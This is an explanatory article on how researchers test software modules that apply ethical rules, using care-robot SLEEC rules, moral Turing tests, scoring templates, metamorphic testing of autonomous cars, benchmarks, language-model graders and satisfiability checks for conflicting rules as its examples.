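# Testing ethical decision rules implemented in software

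## What an ethical module is and what it means to test one

An ethical module is the part of a computer program that applies explicit ethical rules to the actions the program could take next. Researchers have built such modules, nearly always as prototypes, for care robots, uncrewed aircraft and software that advises nurses. They call their field machine ethics. The rules may come from law, professional codes, moral philosophy or good manners. Testing an ethical module means running it, or analysing its code and rules, to find out whether it permits and forbids the right actions. It is hard to define which actions are right, because a program can follow its rules exactly and still do something that nobody who wrote or approved them would have wanted.

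Much of the recent work uses SLEEC rules, a format that Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced in 2022. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, and each rule has the form "when trigger then response unless condition". The format is close enough to English that lawyers and ethicists can draft the rules, and a computer can apply them once engineers have given each word a fixed meaning.

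### One rule of a care robot

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, take their running example from the ALMI project (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction). ALMI's prototype is a mobile robot with an arm, for the home of someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps the user cook a simple pasta dish, and it calls for help after a fall or a fire. The rule for falls begins:

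`when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`

HumanOnFloor is the trigger. A capital letter marks an event, something that happens at an instant, and here the event is the detection of a person lying on the floor. CallEmergencySupport is the response and four minutes is the time limit. The rule then goes on with a defeater, a clause that cancels or replaces the normal response:

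`unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`

The lowercase initial letter marks humanAssents as a measure, a value the robot can read whenever it needs to. The drafters wanted the robot to respect the user's autonomy. No sensor detects autonomy, so they used assent as a stand-in, which speech recognition can detect.

The words "within 4 minutes" occur twice in this rule, first as a deadline for the duty to call and then as the duration of the ban on calling. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines both exactly. If the trigger occurs at time *t*, the robot meets the duty when it makes at least one call between *t* and *t* + 4 minutes, so a call in the last second is enough. It respects the ban when it makes no call in that interval. The ban then lapses, and the rule neither requires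 nor forbids a call, even if the person who refused help is still lying there.

A defeater need not specify a response of its own. Feng and colleagues give this rule for a robot that helps people dress: "when DressingRequest then DressingStarted within 10 minutes unless curtainsOpen". If the curtains are open, the robot no longer has to start dressing the patient within ten minutes, but it may still do so in front of the window. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, argue that "unless" may suggest a ban in ordinary speech but does not impose one: "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" allows Ana to join remotely from Rome. They therefore translate "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ (if ψ is false, φ must hold), and "φ unless ψ in which case χ" as (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ), which adds that χ must hold if ψ is true. ALMI's rule has the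 longer form, so a refusal replaces the duty to call with a duty not to call.

A rule with several defeaters can be ambiguous about whether a later clause counts when the earlier one does not apply. In Troquard and colleagues' example, a user asks a robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them, unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Later clauses override earlier ones. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, call defeaters "hedge clauses". Their rehabilitation robot shows a resting patient the next exercise, unless she did too few repetitions (encourage her), unless she has already had encouragement (ask what she wants), unless the exercise has caused her physical trouble (suspend the session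 and alert a nurse). They nest the clauses, so the robot checks for physical trouble only after encouragement. Calinescu and colleagues' wording appears to let the outermost true condition decide, whether or not the earlier ones hold. If a patient finishes all her repetitions but hurts her knee, the robot shows her the next exercise on the nested reading and alerts the nurse on the other. De Sanctis and colleagues chose their order to avoid needless interruptions, and leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary mission software. A tester still has to know which reading the programmer adopted before calling either result a fault.

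### One decision, from sensor to action

Suppose the user falls while ALMI is fetching ingredients. The camera produces pixels, but the rule refers to a fact, HumanOnFloor. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes how software turns sensor data into facts, a decision component reasons with those facts, and a control system carries out the resulting command in the physical world. Errors can enter when the software converts data into facts. It may mistake a coat for a body, or a "no" from the television for the user's refusal. Someone also had to decide whether a person sitting against the wall with her legs out counts as "on the floor". If a fact is wrong, the module can apply a sound rule correctly and still produce a harmful result.

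Next the program needs candidate actions, such as continuing to fetch, speaking to the user, or placing the call. If no component proposes the call, or the robot has no means of making one, that option is missing, and a module that only chooses among proposals cannot add it. Calinescu and colleagues guard against this early in the design by listing the robot's capabilities beside its rules. ALMI's list includes the ability to check for assent because someone had considered the ethical guidelines. Dennis mentions another remedy, from work by Paul Bremner and colleagues, in which the ethical component could generate its own alternatives.

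The program then applies the rule to the facts. Troquard and colleagues treat this step as logical deduction. Some variables record what the robot has sensed, others stand for obligations to act, and the program works out which obligations follow from the rules and the sensed facts. A fault at this step may lie in the rule itself. For example, a person who has lost consciousness cannot assent, so humanAssents is false, the defeater applies, and the rule forbids the call in a situation where most people would want it. Calinescu and colleagues fix this by adding a measure, userResponsive, so that the ban applies only to someone who is able to answer and does not assent. The robot then needs a way to tell whether a person is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction.

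Finally, the robot acts, and its code or design may be wrong even when the facts, options and rule are all correct. Calinescu and colleagues describe a candidate design whose engineers had inadvertently let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. A checking tool found a run in which the robot took three time units to abandon the ingredients and two more to place the call, exceeding the rule's limit of four. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, discusses a robot that scores the predicted consequences of its actions against Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and warns that a single typing error that still compiles could reverse the robot's priorities.

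All four faults can look the same to a bystander, who sees someone lying on the floor and no call going out in time. A test that records only the final action will detect the failure but won't show which fault caused it, so it helps to log the facts and the candidate actions as well.

### Governors, and rules that nobody wrote by hand

In many designs the ethical module is a governor, a component that vets actions proposed by the rest of the system. In the rule-based kind Nallur describes, the agent submits its plan, the governor compares it with the rules, and the agent proceeds only if the governor approves. De Sanctis and colleagues wrap a similar component, which they call an enforcer, around their robot, and they stress that SLEEC rules limit how a robot responds to circumstances and do not set its goals. Dennis contrasts such constraint-based systems with global ones, in which every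 decision is an ethical decision and ethical reasoning is part of all other reasoning. A tester can detach a governor from the robot, give it invented facts and proposals, and judge its answers, but has to test a global system as a whole because its ethical reasoning can't be separated out. Testing a governor alone is still limited, because the governor vets only the actions that reach it.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) restates a related distinction that the philosopher James Moor drew in 2006. An explicitly ethical system considers right and wrong when it makes decisions, as programs with an ethical module do. An implicitly ethical system does not, but it still makes ethical decisions because of how its designers specified and built it.

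*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways to build such a module. In a top-down approach, designers choose the rules or the moral theory, while in a bottom-up approach, the program learns from data. In one of the paper's examples of learning, Michael and Susan Anderson gave a program pairs of actions, one more ethical than the other, and it extracted a principle that a person can read. In another, David Abel and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to rewards and penalties. This method may not produce a written rule. The difference matters for testing because existing verification techniques still apply when learning produces explicit rules, as Dennis and Fisher point out. Charisi and colleagues observe that designers still make a moral choice when the program learns, because they partly choose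 a moral theory when they decide which features of a situation it considers, such as the consequences or the agent's motives.

Systems commonly combine hand-written rules with trained components. ALMI's rules are hand-written, but trained components supply its facts. Calinescu and colleagues propose also training the robot on examples of compliant and non-compliant behaviour, with the written rules acting as guardrails during operation.

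### Three meanings of "intended"

Software engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a program meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification describes what people want. For ALMI, verification means checking that the call goes out within four minutes of a fall when the user agrees to it. Validation means deciding whether four minutes is soon enough and whether a refusal should block the call at all.

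Each test also needs a test oracle, which decides whether the output is right or wrong. The oracle can be a logical formula, a second program or a panel of nurses. Finding one is hardest in an edge case, a rare or unforeseen combination of circumstances in which a rule may give an unintended result. For example, a user might fall, refuse help and pass out a minute later. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, the defeater's condition is evaluated at the moment of the trigger, so the ban on calling continues for three more minutes even though the user is unconscious.

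Charisi and colleagues define validation as confirming that the finished system has the "intended behavior" in its target environment. That behavior can differ greatly depending on whose intentions count, as a case that Dennis and Fisher report from their own work shows. They and their colleagues programmed a smart home to reason by the principle of double effect, a doctrine with roots in Catholic theology for actions that have both good and bad consequences. Among other conditions, the principle forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The programmers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, for the electricity. They then tested the program on a fire in the dark. The house should have turned on the lights and evacuated everyone, and the two values summed to +9. But people needed the lights to see their way to safety, so having the lights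 on was a bad consequence serving as the means to a good one, and the program ruled the evacuation impermissible.

The program had applied the written rule correctly, but the result was the opposite of what the programmers meant, because they had not fully grasped the conditions of the principle. The result is also very unlikely to have matched the values of the people such a house would serve. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that a system still needs checking after its stakeholders, the people whom it affects or who answer for it, have approved the rules. Every line of the model looked like common sense, and they think many readers would have approved it. Even the programmers did not fully agree on what they intended. The team could not settle on a repair when it first presented the system, and Dennis and Fisher later leaned towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect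 of the lights, which would take it out of the causal chain.

Stakeholders disagree too. Charisi and colleagues write that designers, users and regulators each have their own reasons for wanting ethical behaviour, and suspect that these groups may need to be divided further. They cite a poll on whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, where respondents' answers depended on who owned the robot.

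Testers therefore have to state which standard they are testing against. When ALMI makes no call for an unconscious user, it passes a test against the original written rule but fails one against the rule's purpose. Engineers have to correct a program that departs from the written rule, but if the rule itself departs from what people want, correcting the program won't help, and the drafters have to go back to the stakeholders.

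### How researchers have usually evaluated such systems

Most evaluations in machine ethics have been small, and many have used dilemmas. The best known is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Nallur lists three other popular dilemmas, including one about a health-care robot that might lie to get a patient to exercise, and finds no generally accepted test cases. Of the ten implementations he compares, he reports a user study for three and a simulation for five, including two that had both. The other four had neither, although one of them, a decision component for uncrewed aircraft, had been formally verified.

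Dilemmas make poor test oracles, though they appeal to engineers looking for a benchmark. Dennis and Fisher note that people disagree on the correct answer to many trolley problems, and that slight changes in how a problem is described shift their judgements considerably. Trolley problems also would not have exposed the slow emergency call or the unconscious user.

The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) found that some authors presented no formal evaluation, only a few example scenarios, or a statement that the results looked reasonable, often without explaining what "reasonable" meant. For learned ethics, the review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) still listed systematic evaluation as an open problem. Work on SLEEC rules has focused on drafting and formally checking them, and De Sanctis and colleagues wrote in 2026 that implementation and testing "remain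 largely unexplored". They contributed nine rules for the rehabilitation robot, tried them in simulation and on a real machine, and published them as a benchmark.

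## Deciding whether a tested decision was right

A test compares what a program did with what it should have done. A tester can check a wage calculation by hand, but may have no reliable answer to compare with a program's decision about whether a care robot should tell a daughter that her mother has skipped her medication. Software engineers call this lack of a reliable answer the oracle problem.

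Sometimes a tester lacks the right answer only because nobody has worked it out. Liang, Tan and colleagues point out in *AUTOMT* (2025) that traffic is too complex for anyone to list the expected behaviour of a self-driving car in every situation. In other cases, people have thought about the answer and still disagree. Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues note in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making* that each side of a dilemma may have valid arguments, and more work by the tester won't settle that disagreement.

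Judging a decision is easy when the tester only checks whether ALMI made its call within the time limit, because a short script can compare the times of the fall and the call in the log. It is harder in validation, and when no rule covers the situation. In those cases, researchers have used expert opinion, scoring formulas, comparisons between related cases and shared sets of examples.

### Asking ethicists

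In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers alone. Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a moral version in 2000, in which an observer compares the behaviour of a machine with that of a person without knowing which is which. A comparative variant tests whether the machine's behaviour is at least as good as the person's.

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, count how many of a program's answers match those of ethicists, without disguising the program. The program, GenEth, learns an ethical principle from cases an ethicist has already decided. It gives each action a whole-number score for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Suppose a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car's automatic control could take over. Taking over scores −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, +1 for keeping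 to the speed limit and −1 for preventing harm to people. Leaving the driver in control scores +1, −1 and +1. The ethicist prefers to leave the driver in control, so GenEth subtracts the first set of scores from the second and stores the result, (+2, −2, +2), as an example of a right choice. It then searches for a principle, expressed as minimum values for such differences, that fits every right choice but doesn't fit any of those choices when reversed.

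The Andersons tested the learned principles with 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered the questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. All five agreed with the program on 17 questions, and a majority agreed with it on each of the other 11.

The figure somewhat overstates how well GenEth did. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions also came from GenEth's training cases, which its method guarantees the principle will fit. When an outside ethicist agrees with the program on one of these, it shows that they share the project ethicist's opinion, but not how well the principle handles a new situation. In the driving part, only two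 of the eight questions were new, and one of those was a training case about a bale of hay on the road, with the vehicle close behind removed.

The ethicists read a sentence describing the situation, while the program, GenEth, worked with numbers that somebody had assigned to it. The Andersons expect that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would raise agreement. It might, but the new wording would also tell the ethicists which features to weigh. If GenEth had overlooked a feature that matters, the ethicists would be more likely to overlook it too, so the test would be more likely to miss the fault.

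A panel can catch a principle that experts plainly reject. It can also identify questions on which ethicists genuinely disagree, and the Andersons hold that machines should not decide those questions. Their panel disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment. But a panel that judges written cases can't discover that a robot mistook a coat for a body, or correct an error that its members share with the programmers.

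Arnold and Scheutz object to moral Turing tests altogether, and Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, agree. On this view, the test examines conversation, while morality is mainly about action. A robot could explain why a fallen person needs help and then fail to call for it. Imitation is also a poor standard because a machine might deceive the judge, reach acceptable answers by bad reasoning, or copy avoidable human failings. Arnold and Scheutz would prefer designers to build a reasoning process that people can inspect and that reliably predicts what the system will do.

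The objection applies less to GenEth than to the original proposal, because GenEth did not have to pass for a person and anyone can read the principle it learned. It applies more strongly to an experiment in which Aharoni and co-authors (2024) showed 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The participants, who did not know the source, rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. The researchers consider this consistent with passing the comparative test. But the participants rated written arguments rather than actions, and language models are especially good at producing persuasive text.

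Defenders of the test have replied. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) presents it as a good sufficiency test for whether an artificial intelligence acts morally, meaning that passing is enough to show that it does. *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025) responds to a reply by Proudfoot. Even if the defence succeeds, it is of limited use to an engineer. A system can fail a sufficiency test and still act morally, so a failure does not show that anything needs fixing.

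### Scoring the options

A tester can also write down how good or bad each action is and let a program compute the verdict. Akintunde and colleagues provide templates for this, based on three families of moral theory. The deontological template judges an action by rules or duties, the consequentialist template judges it by its effects, and the virtue ethics template compares the system's behaviour with that of an exemplary agent. All three treat the system as a black box, with the tester controlling what it perceives and recording what it does.

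Under the deontological template, each action has a value, and the system passes if its action falls short of the best one by no more than a tolerance, ε:

value of the ideal action − value of the actual action ≤ ε

Akintunde and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with an ambulance behind it. They assign a value of −1 to not giving way, −0.5 to damaging another car and −2 to hitting a person. They say the car fails if it blocks the ambulance to avoid damaging another vehicle, but passes if it blocks the ambulance because giving way would kill or seriously injure a pedestrian. The table covers both cases and two others at three tolerances, assuming that giving way without harming anything scores 0.

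| Situation | What the car does | Shortfall | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way would damage a car | Blocks the ambulance | −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Giving way would hit a pedestrian | Blocks the ambulance | −1 − (−1) = 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Giving way would hit a pedestrian | Gives way and hits the pedestrian | −1 − (−2) = 1 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
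| The road is clear | Blocks the ambulance | 0 − (−1) = 1 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The paper's two verdicts therefore require a tolerance below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the car may delay an ambulance to avoid damaging somebody's paintwork. At 1, it may run over a pedestrian to let the ambulance through, or block the ambulance on an empty road. Whoever sets the tolerance is making an ethical decision, even if the value is stored in a configuration file with ordinary technical settings.

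With only these three penalties, a tolerance of 0.25 gives the same verdicts as a tolerance of zero. A tolerance becomes useful when values vary continuously. Autonomous systems often behave slightly differently from run to run, and if the penalty grew with each second of delay, a tester would not want to fail a car for being a tenth of a second late to move over. But a tolerance also makes the sizes of the penalties matter. With a tolerance of zero, the verdicts in this example depend only on which action is worse, so changing the penalty for hitting a person from −2 to −200 would not change them. With a tolerance of 1, the same change would turn the pass in the third row into a fail. Akintunde and colleagues call their values a rough indication and expect real values will often need several dimensions.

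The formula also requires the tester to know the ideal action. If the car could have pulled onto a verge but the tester forgot that option, blocking the ambulance looks like the best action and passes. This is the missing-option fault again, this time in the test. The template also scores only the last action the tester observed, so a car that blocks the ambulance for a minute and then moves aside passes a check made at the end. The tester therefore has to stop the scenario at earlier points as well.

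The consequentialist template covers the whole sequence of actions and their effects on the surroundings. In the ambulance case, the tester would estimate the harm to the car itself, other vehicles, other road users and the patient, then weight the estimates and add them up. A minute's delay now counts if it harms the patient. But the tester needs a model of how the delay affects the patient, and an error in that model can lead the tester to judge the car's decision wrong when it was right.

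For virtue ethics, the authors define a "robotic saint" as a collection of situations paired with what an ideal driver would do in them. The system conforms if everything it does is within ε of something the saint does, and everything the saint does is within ε of something the system does. A second version of the test measures whether the system's behaviour gets closer to the saint's as the recorded sequences get longer. The authors suggest learning the saint from driving logs, with accidents as negative examples. But ordinary drivers' logs include bad habits, and years of tailgating without a crash would count as ideal driving.

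Akintunde and colleagues expect the values to need correcting after the first attempt. They propose showing stakeholders a selection of passes and failures and asking which verdicts are wrong. A learning program then adjusts the values, and the cycle repeats until nobody disputes any more of the oracle's verdicts, though the car may still fail many of the tests. Stakeholders can each train a separate oracle, and the authors see the remaining differences as a basis for negotiation. This could help people with little influence over a design to show exactly what they object to. When the proposal was published, the authors were still building a driving simulator to try it out. Stakeholders can only correct the verdicts they are shown, so the results depend heavily on which ones are selected.

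### Comparing related cases

A tester who can't say what the right output is may still know how two outputs should relate. For example, people can agree that ALMI should treat two users alike if they differ only in their accent, even if they haven't settled when it should call for help. Such a requirement is a metamorphic relation, and if the two outputs violate it, at least one of them is wrong.

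Liang and colleagues collected 38 rules from German traffic law and 72 from California's, and had language models turn them into relations. For example, when a car approaches an intersection and the tester adds a red light to the scene, the car should slow down. Few people would dispute this relation, because a legislature has already decided what drivers must do at a red light. Their system creates the second scene by editing real driving footage. It detected up to 20.55% more violations than the methods they compared it with.

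Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, apply the same approach to crashes that a car can no longer avoid, where there is less legal guidance. They derive four relations, partly from a German ethics commission's guidelines on automated driving and partly from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected choices about such crashes from millions of people in 233 countries and territories.

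| Principle | What the relation requires | Support that Tang and colleagues cite |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Two scenes that differ only in a protected attribute, such as age or gender, produce identical driving | The German guidelines prohibit discrimination by personal characteristics |
| People before animals | The car is less likely to hit the person than the animal | Near-universal preference in the Moral Machine; the German guidelines |
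| Fewest casualties | Casualties do not exceed the number of people in the emptier lane | Moral Machine participants consistently spared more lives |
| Regard for traffic rules | The car is more likely to hit people who are breaking the rules than people who are obeying them | A survey in which 86% chose to hit a girl crossing on red over an elderly woman crossing on green |

Of the four formulas, only equal treatment compares two scenes. The other three each describe what should happen within a single scene, so they need an expected answer, which Tang and colleagues take from surveys and guidelines. Equal treatment needs no expected answer, but it catches fewer wrong decisions, since a car that drives straight ahead whoever is in the way satisfies it.

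Tang and colleagues illustrate the method on the automated driver built into VIRES VTD, a commercial-grade driving simulator. They gave the car a high initial speed, such as 100 km/h, so that it could not stop in time. In one scene, a woman stood on a crossing in front of the car and a girl stood in the lane to the left, and the car tended to hit the girl. In another, a pedestrian and a boar were on the crossing, and the car hit the pedestrian. They write that the system "chose" to hit the pedestrian and that it may not have prioritised protecting people.

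Neither result shows that the driver made a moral choice. A car that always swerves left in an emergency would hit whoever stood on the left. The paper describes only one arrangement of the woman and the girl, so the obvious next test is to swap them. The driver might also have failed to recognise one of the figures. Tang and colleagues cite a finding that the perception software in existing systems misses children at a rate 20.14% higher than adults. For the boar, a tester could swap the positions and then replace the animal with a cardboard box. If the car's path stays the same throughout, the driver was probably avoiding obstacles regardless of what they were. The relation for animals is also a claim about probabilities, so checking it takes many runs, but the paper gives no number of runs for either scene.

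Hitting the pedestrian is a bad outcome whatever caused it, and the test is useful because it exposes that outcome. Tang and colleagues leave the cause to a later search for the responsible module.

The relations also differ in how widely people agree with them. Hardly anyone would save a boar over a person, but the relation about traffic rules makes a child who runs across on red the preferred target. The survey supports this relation less strongly than the 86% figure suggests, because the girl was in the straight lane and respondents could spare the woman by letting the car carry on. Some may have objected to swerving into someone and cared little about the lights. Tang and colleagues say that relations should be universally recognised and widely accepted, and this one probably does not meet that standard.

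The relations can also conflict. Suppose two people are crossing on red in one lane and one person is crossing on green in the other. The car should hit the single pedestrian under the principle of fewest casualties, but the pair under the principle of regard for traffic rules. Tang and colleagues avoid this conflict when they test casualties by making the people in the two lanes differ only in number. That gives a cleaner test but does not show what the car should do when the two principles disagree.

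### Benchmarks that nobody else uses

Researchers in many branches of AI compare their systems on benchmarks, which are shared collections of problems with an agreed way of scoring them. In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan looked for equivalents in machine ethics. They describe a crowd-sourced collection of dilemmas and a set of cases for an eldercare robot, both of which would need translating before a program could use them. They also describe fifteen text-based adventure games with moral labels and a simulated electricity grid in which programs learn to distribute energy ethically. As far as they know, no team uses another team's benchmark. Two teams that each report an ethical robot have therefore usually tested on different problems, so nobody can tell which robot did better.

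Dennis and colleagues point to four difficulties. One is that benchmark designers often fail to say what ability they are measuring. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to turn a photograph of an ex-partner into pornography. The chatbot makes a moral judgement if it retrieves the information that this is wrong, and a moral decision if it refuses. Most benchmarks for language models test judgement. Someone testing a governor cares mainly about the decision, and a good score for judgement doesn't guarantee good decisions.

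Who will act on the answer also matters. In a well-known example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could save his life by breaking into Carla's house and taking some of hers. A program that advises Hal leaves the decision to him, but a robot that breaks in by itself does not. Dennis and colleagues point out that the right act for a person may be wrong for a machine in the same circumstances. If the right answers differ, a benchmark that uses one answer key for both the advisory program and the robot would mark one of them wrongly.

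Judging a decision also depends on which features should count. A written dilemma states them, for example that privacy or distress is involved, but a robot has to work out from its sensors that someone's privacy is at stake. Systems also differ widely in what they treat as ethical. GenEth's designers included a robot's readiness for its duties, which affects how often it recharges, while a system built on the rules of war may protect cultural sites without relating them to any more general value. Dennis and colleagues want systems to give reasons for their choices, partly so that someone who disagrees with a choice can still see that the machine made it competently.

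The last difficulty is the oracle problem itself, since many cases have no single correct answer. Dennis and colleagues would let a benchmark specify a range of acceptable outcomes. When the user falls, refuses help and then stops responding, some judges would have ALMI call an ambulance at once and others would have it ask again first, but they could all rule out going back to cooking the pasta. A test that accepts either of the first two responses can catch the worst behaviour even if the judges disagree about which response is best.

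In other cases, people largely agree on the right decision, such as that a household robot should leave its task in an emergency. Dennis and colleagues consider such basic competence under-studied. Dennis's *Evaluating Machine Ethics* lists moral competence as one proposed category of test example, alongside privacy, trade-offs between values, breaking rules, and choices between people, animals and property. A collection covering all of these would still need someone to maintain it and other teams to adopt it, as do the nine rules for the rehabilitation robot.

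### Language models as graders

Panels of ethicists are slow and expensive. A tester could instead give a language model the scenario and the log and have it judge whether the robot acted rightly. Some benchmarks for language models already use automated graders. Liang and colleagues use a model more narrowly, to answer three yes-or-no questions about each relation another model has extracted, such as whether the relation agrees with the traffic rule. As a sensible precaution, they then had three human experts rate the relations against the original rules.

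Recent evidence on models' moral judgement gives several reasons for such precautions. Dennis and colleagues report on Morables, a 2025 benchmark of 709 fables and short stories for which a model must pick the right moral from several options. When the developers altered the stories or the options, even strong models were brittle and sometimes refuted their own earlier answers. A grader with this weakness could pass a robot's decision when asked whether it was acceptable and fail the same decision when asked whether it was wrong. The models had probably seen many of the fables in training, so their scores on the unaltered versions may overstate their ability.

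Another 2025 benchmark, DailyDilemmas, contains 1,360 everyday conflicts between values, each with two possible actions and no official answer. DailyDilemmas found that the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation, had only a limited effect on which values the model put first. So if a tester wants a model to grade decisions by a hospital policy that puts a patient's autonomy above her comfort, writing the policy into the prompt may not be enough.

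Models also have their own moral leanings. The Greatest Good Benchmark (2024) measured how far they accept utilitarian ideas and found that many strongly endorse equal concern for everyone's welfare but reject harming one person to help others. This combination did not fully match the views of ordinary people or any standard philosophical position. Because many models share it, a second model's agreement adds less assurance than a second person's would.

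The grader can also change between tests, because companies update models, safety rules and hidden prompts, often under the same product name. An ethical module that passes in March may therefore fail in June even if the module itself hasn't changed. Dennis and colleagues recommend recording the version, date and full configuration, saving the outputs and repeating the evaluation at intervals to measure drift.

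This evidence is indirect, because the benchmarks record models' own answers about what is right, whereas a grader judges another program's logged decision against a standard that the tester supplies. That may be easier, particularly if the standard is a detailed rule, and newer models may be more consistent than those in the 2024 and 2025 studies. A tester can check how well a grader performs by giving it decisions that people have already judged, including some that are plainly wrong. The tester can also use metamorphic relations, since rewording the question or reversing the order of the options should not change the verdict. A person should decide any case where the verdict does change. People also need to check a sample of the unchanged verdicts, because the grader may still be consistently wrong.

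## Checking the rules against each other before any code runs

If one rule requires the robot ALMI to call for help and another forbids the call at the same moment, ALMI cannot obey both. A tester can find this conflict by reading the rules, without asking ethicists or running the robot. Researchers use the term "well-formedness issue" for any fault in a rule set that logic alone can find. Such faults are likely when lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users each contribute rules with their own priorities, though Feng and colleagues point out that a single author can also produce them.

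### Turning rules into formulas

The simplest translation uses variables that are either true or false. Troquard and colleagues' rule about opening the curtains becomes, in slightly simplified form:

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

Here *a* means that the user asks the robot to open the curtains, *d* that she is dressed and *h* that she is highly distressed. The robot's possible obligations are to open the curtains (*o*), to keep them closed (*n*) and to say why (*s*). If she asks while undressed and not highly distressed, *n* and *s* follow. The formula can't express a deadline because it doesn't represent time.

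Feng and colleagues add time by working with traces. A trace is a series of moments, each with a time, the events that occur then and the value of every measure. The rule "when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes" becomes the statement that, for every request in the trace at time *t* from a user who is not underdressed, the curtains open between *t* and *t* + 30. A program called a satisfiability checker looks for a trace that makes a collection of such statements all true, or for a proof that there is none.

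Two rules can contradict each other even when some trace obeys both. For example, any trace in which A never happens obeys both "when A then B" and "when A then not B". Feng and colleagues therefore add a statement that something, such as A, does happen, and check whether any trace fits both that statement and the rules. Four of their five well-formedness issues reduce to this kind of check.

| Issue | What the checker looks for | When there is a fault |
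|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | A trace that obeys every rule and triggers the rule under test | No such trace exists |
| Redundancy | A trace that obeys all the other rules and breaks the rule under test | No such trace exists |
| Over-restrictiveness | A trace that obeys every rule and contains a behaviour the system is meant to provide | No such trace exists |
| Insufficiency | A trace that obeys every rule and contains a behaviour somebody wants to prevent | Such a trace exists |
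| Situational conflict | A history that breaks no rule so far, triggers the rule under test and cannot continue without a breach | Such a history exists |

Adding "when OpenCurtainRequest then not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes" to the curtain rule above creates a vacuous conflict, because every request from a dressed user then guarantees that a rule will be broken.

A situational conflict arises only after a particular sequence of events. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, a deliberately artificial one, the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling support, and must keep them closed for 30 minutes after a dressed user asks for them to be opened. If the robot calls support at minute 1 and the user asks at minute 11, it must keep the curtains closed until minute 41, which is also the deadline for opening them. Opening them at minute 5 would have avoided the conflict.

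The first curtain rule, which requires the curtains to open within 30 minutes, becomes redundant if two other rules require the robot to signal at once that it is about to open the curtains for a dressed user, and to open them within 20 minutes of signalling. If the robot had 40 minutes after signalling, the first curtain rule would matter again.

Rules are over-restrictive if they prevent the system from doing what it is meant to do. For example, if the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling, it must leave within 25 minutes of the fall. It therefore cannot stay with her for half an hour after the fall, even if the designers want it to.

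The rule about dressing a patient "unless curtainsOpen" is an example of insufficiency, because it still lets the robot dress her with the curtains open. If someone lists this as a concern, the checker can produce a trace in which the robot does it without breaking any rule.

A conflict can hide other faults. No rule can stop a person from falling, but if two rules contradict each other whenever someone falls, no trace that contains a fall can obey both. The checker then finds no trace for any concern that involves a fall, so the rules seem to prevent behaviour they never address. Other rules about falls seem redundant for the same reason. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend repairing vacuous conflicts first, then situational conflicts, then insufficiency and over-restrictiveness, and finally redundancy.

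### A fall and then a fire

ALMI's rule for falls forbids an emergency call for four minutes if the person on the floor does not assent. Another of its rules deals with fire:

`when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes`

Suppose the user falls at 12:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01. The fire rule requires a call by 12:03, but the fall rule forbids one through 12:04, so ALMI will break a rule whatever it does.

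Calinescu and colleagues use this conflict to illustrate checking, but they give the ban's length as four minutes in their table of rules and three in their text. They also don't work out exactly which alarm times cause the conflict. The calculation below, which is not theirs, applies Feng and colleagues' definitions to the published rules. Under those definitions, the ban and the deadline both include their end points.

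Count time in minutes from the fall, and let the ban last *b* minutes and the alarm sound at minute *a*. The ban covers the interval from 0 to *b*, and the call is due between *a* and *a* + 2. ALMI has no way out if the second interval lies entirely inside the first:

0 ≤ a ≤ b − 2

With the four-minute ban in the table, the conflict arises if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall. Shortening the ban to three minutes reduces this period to the first minute.

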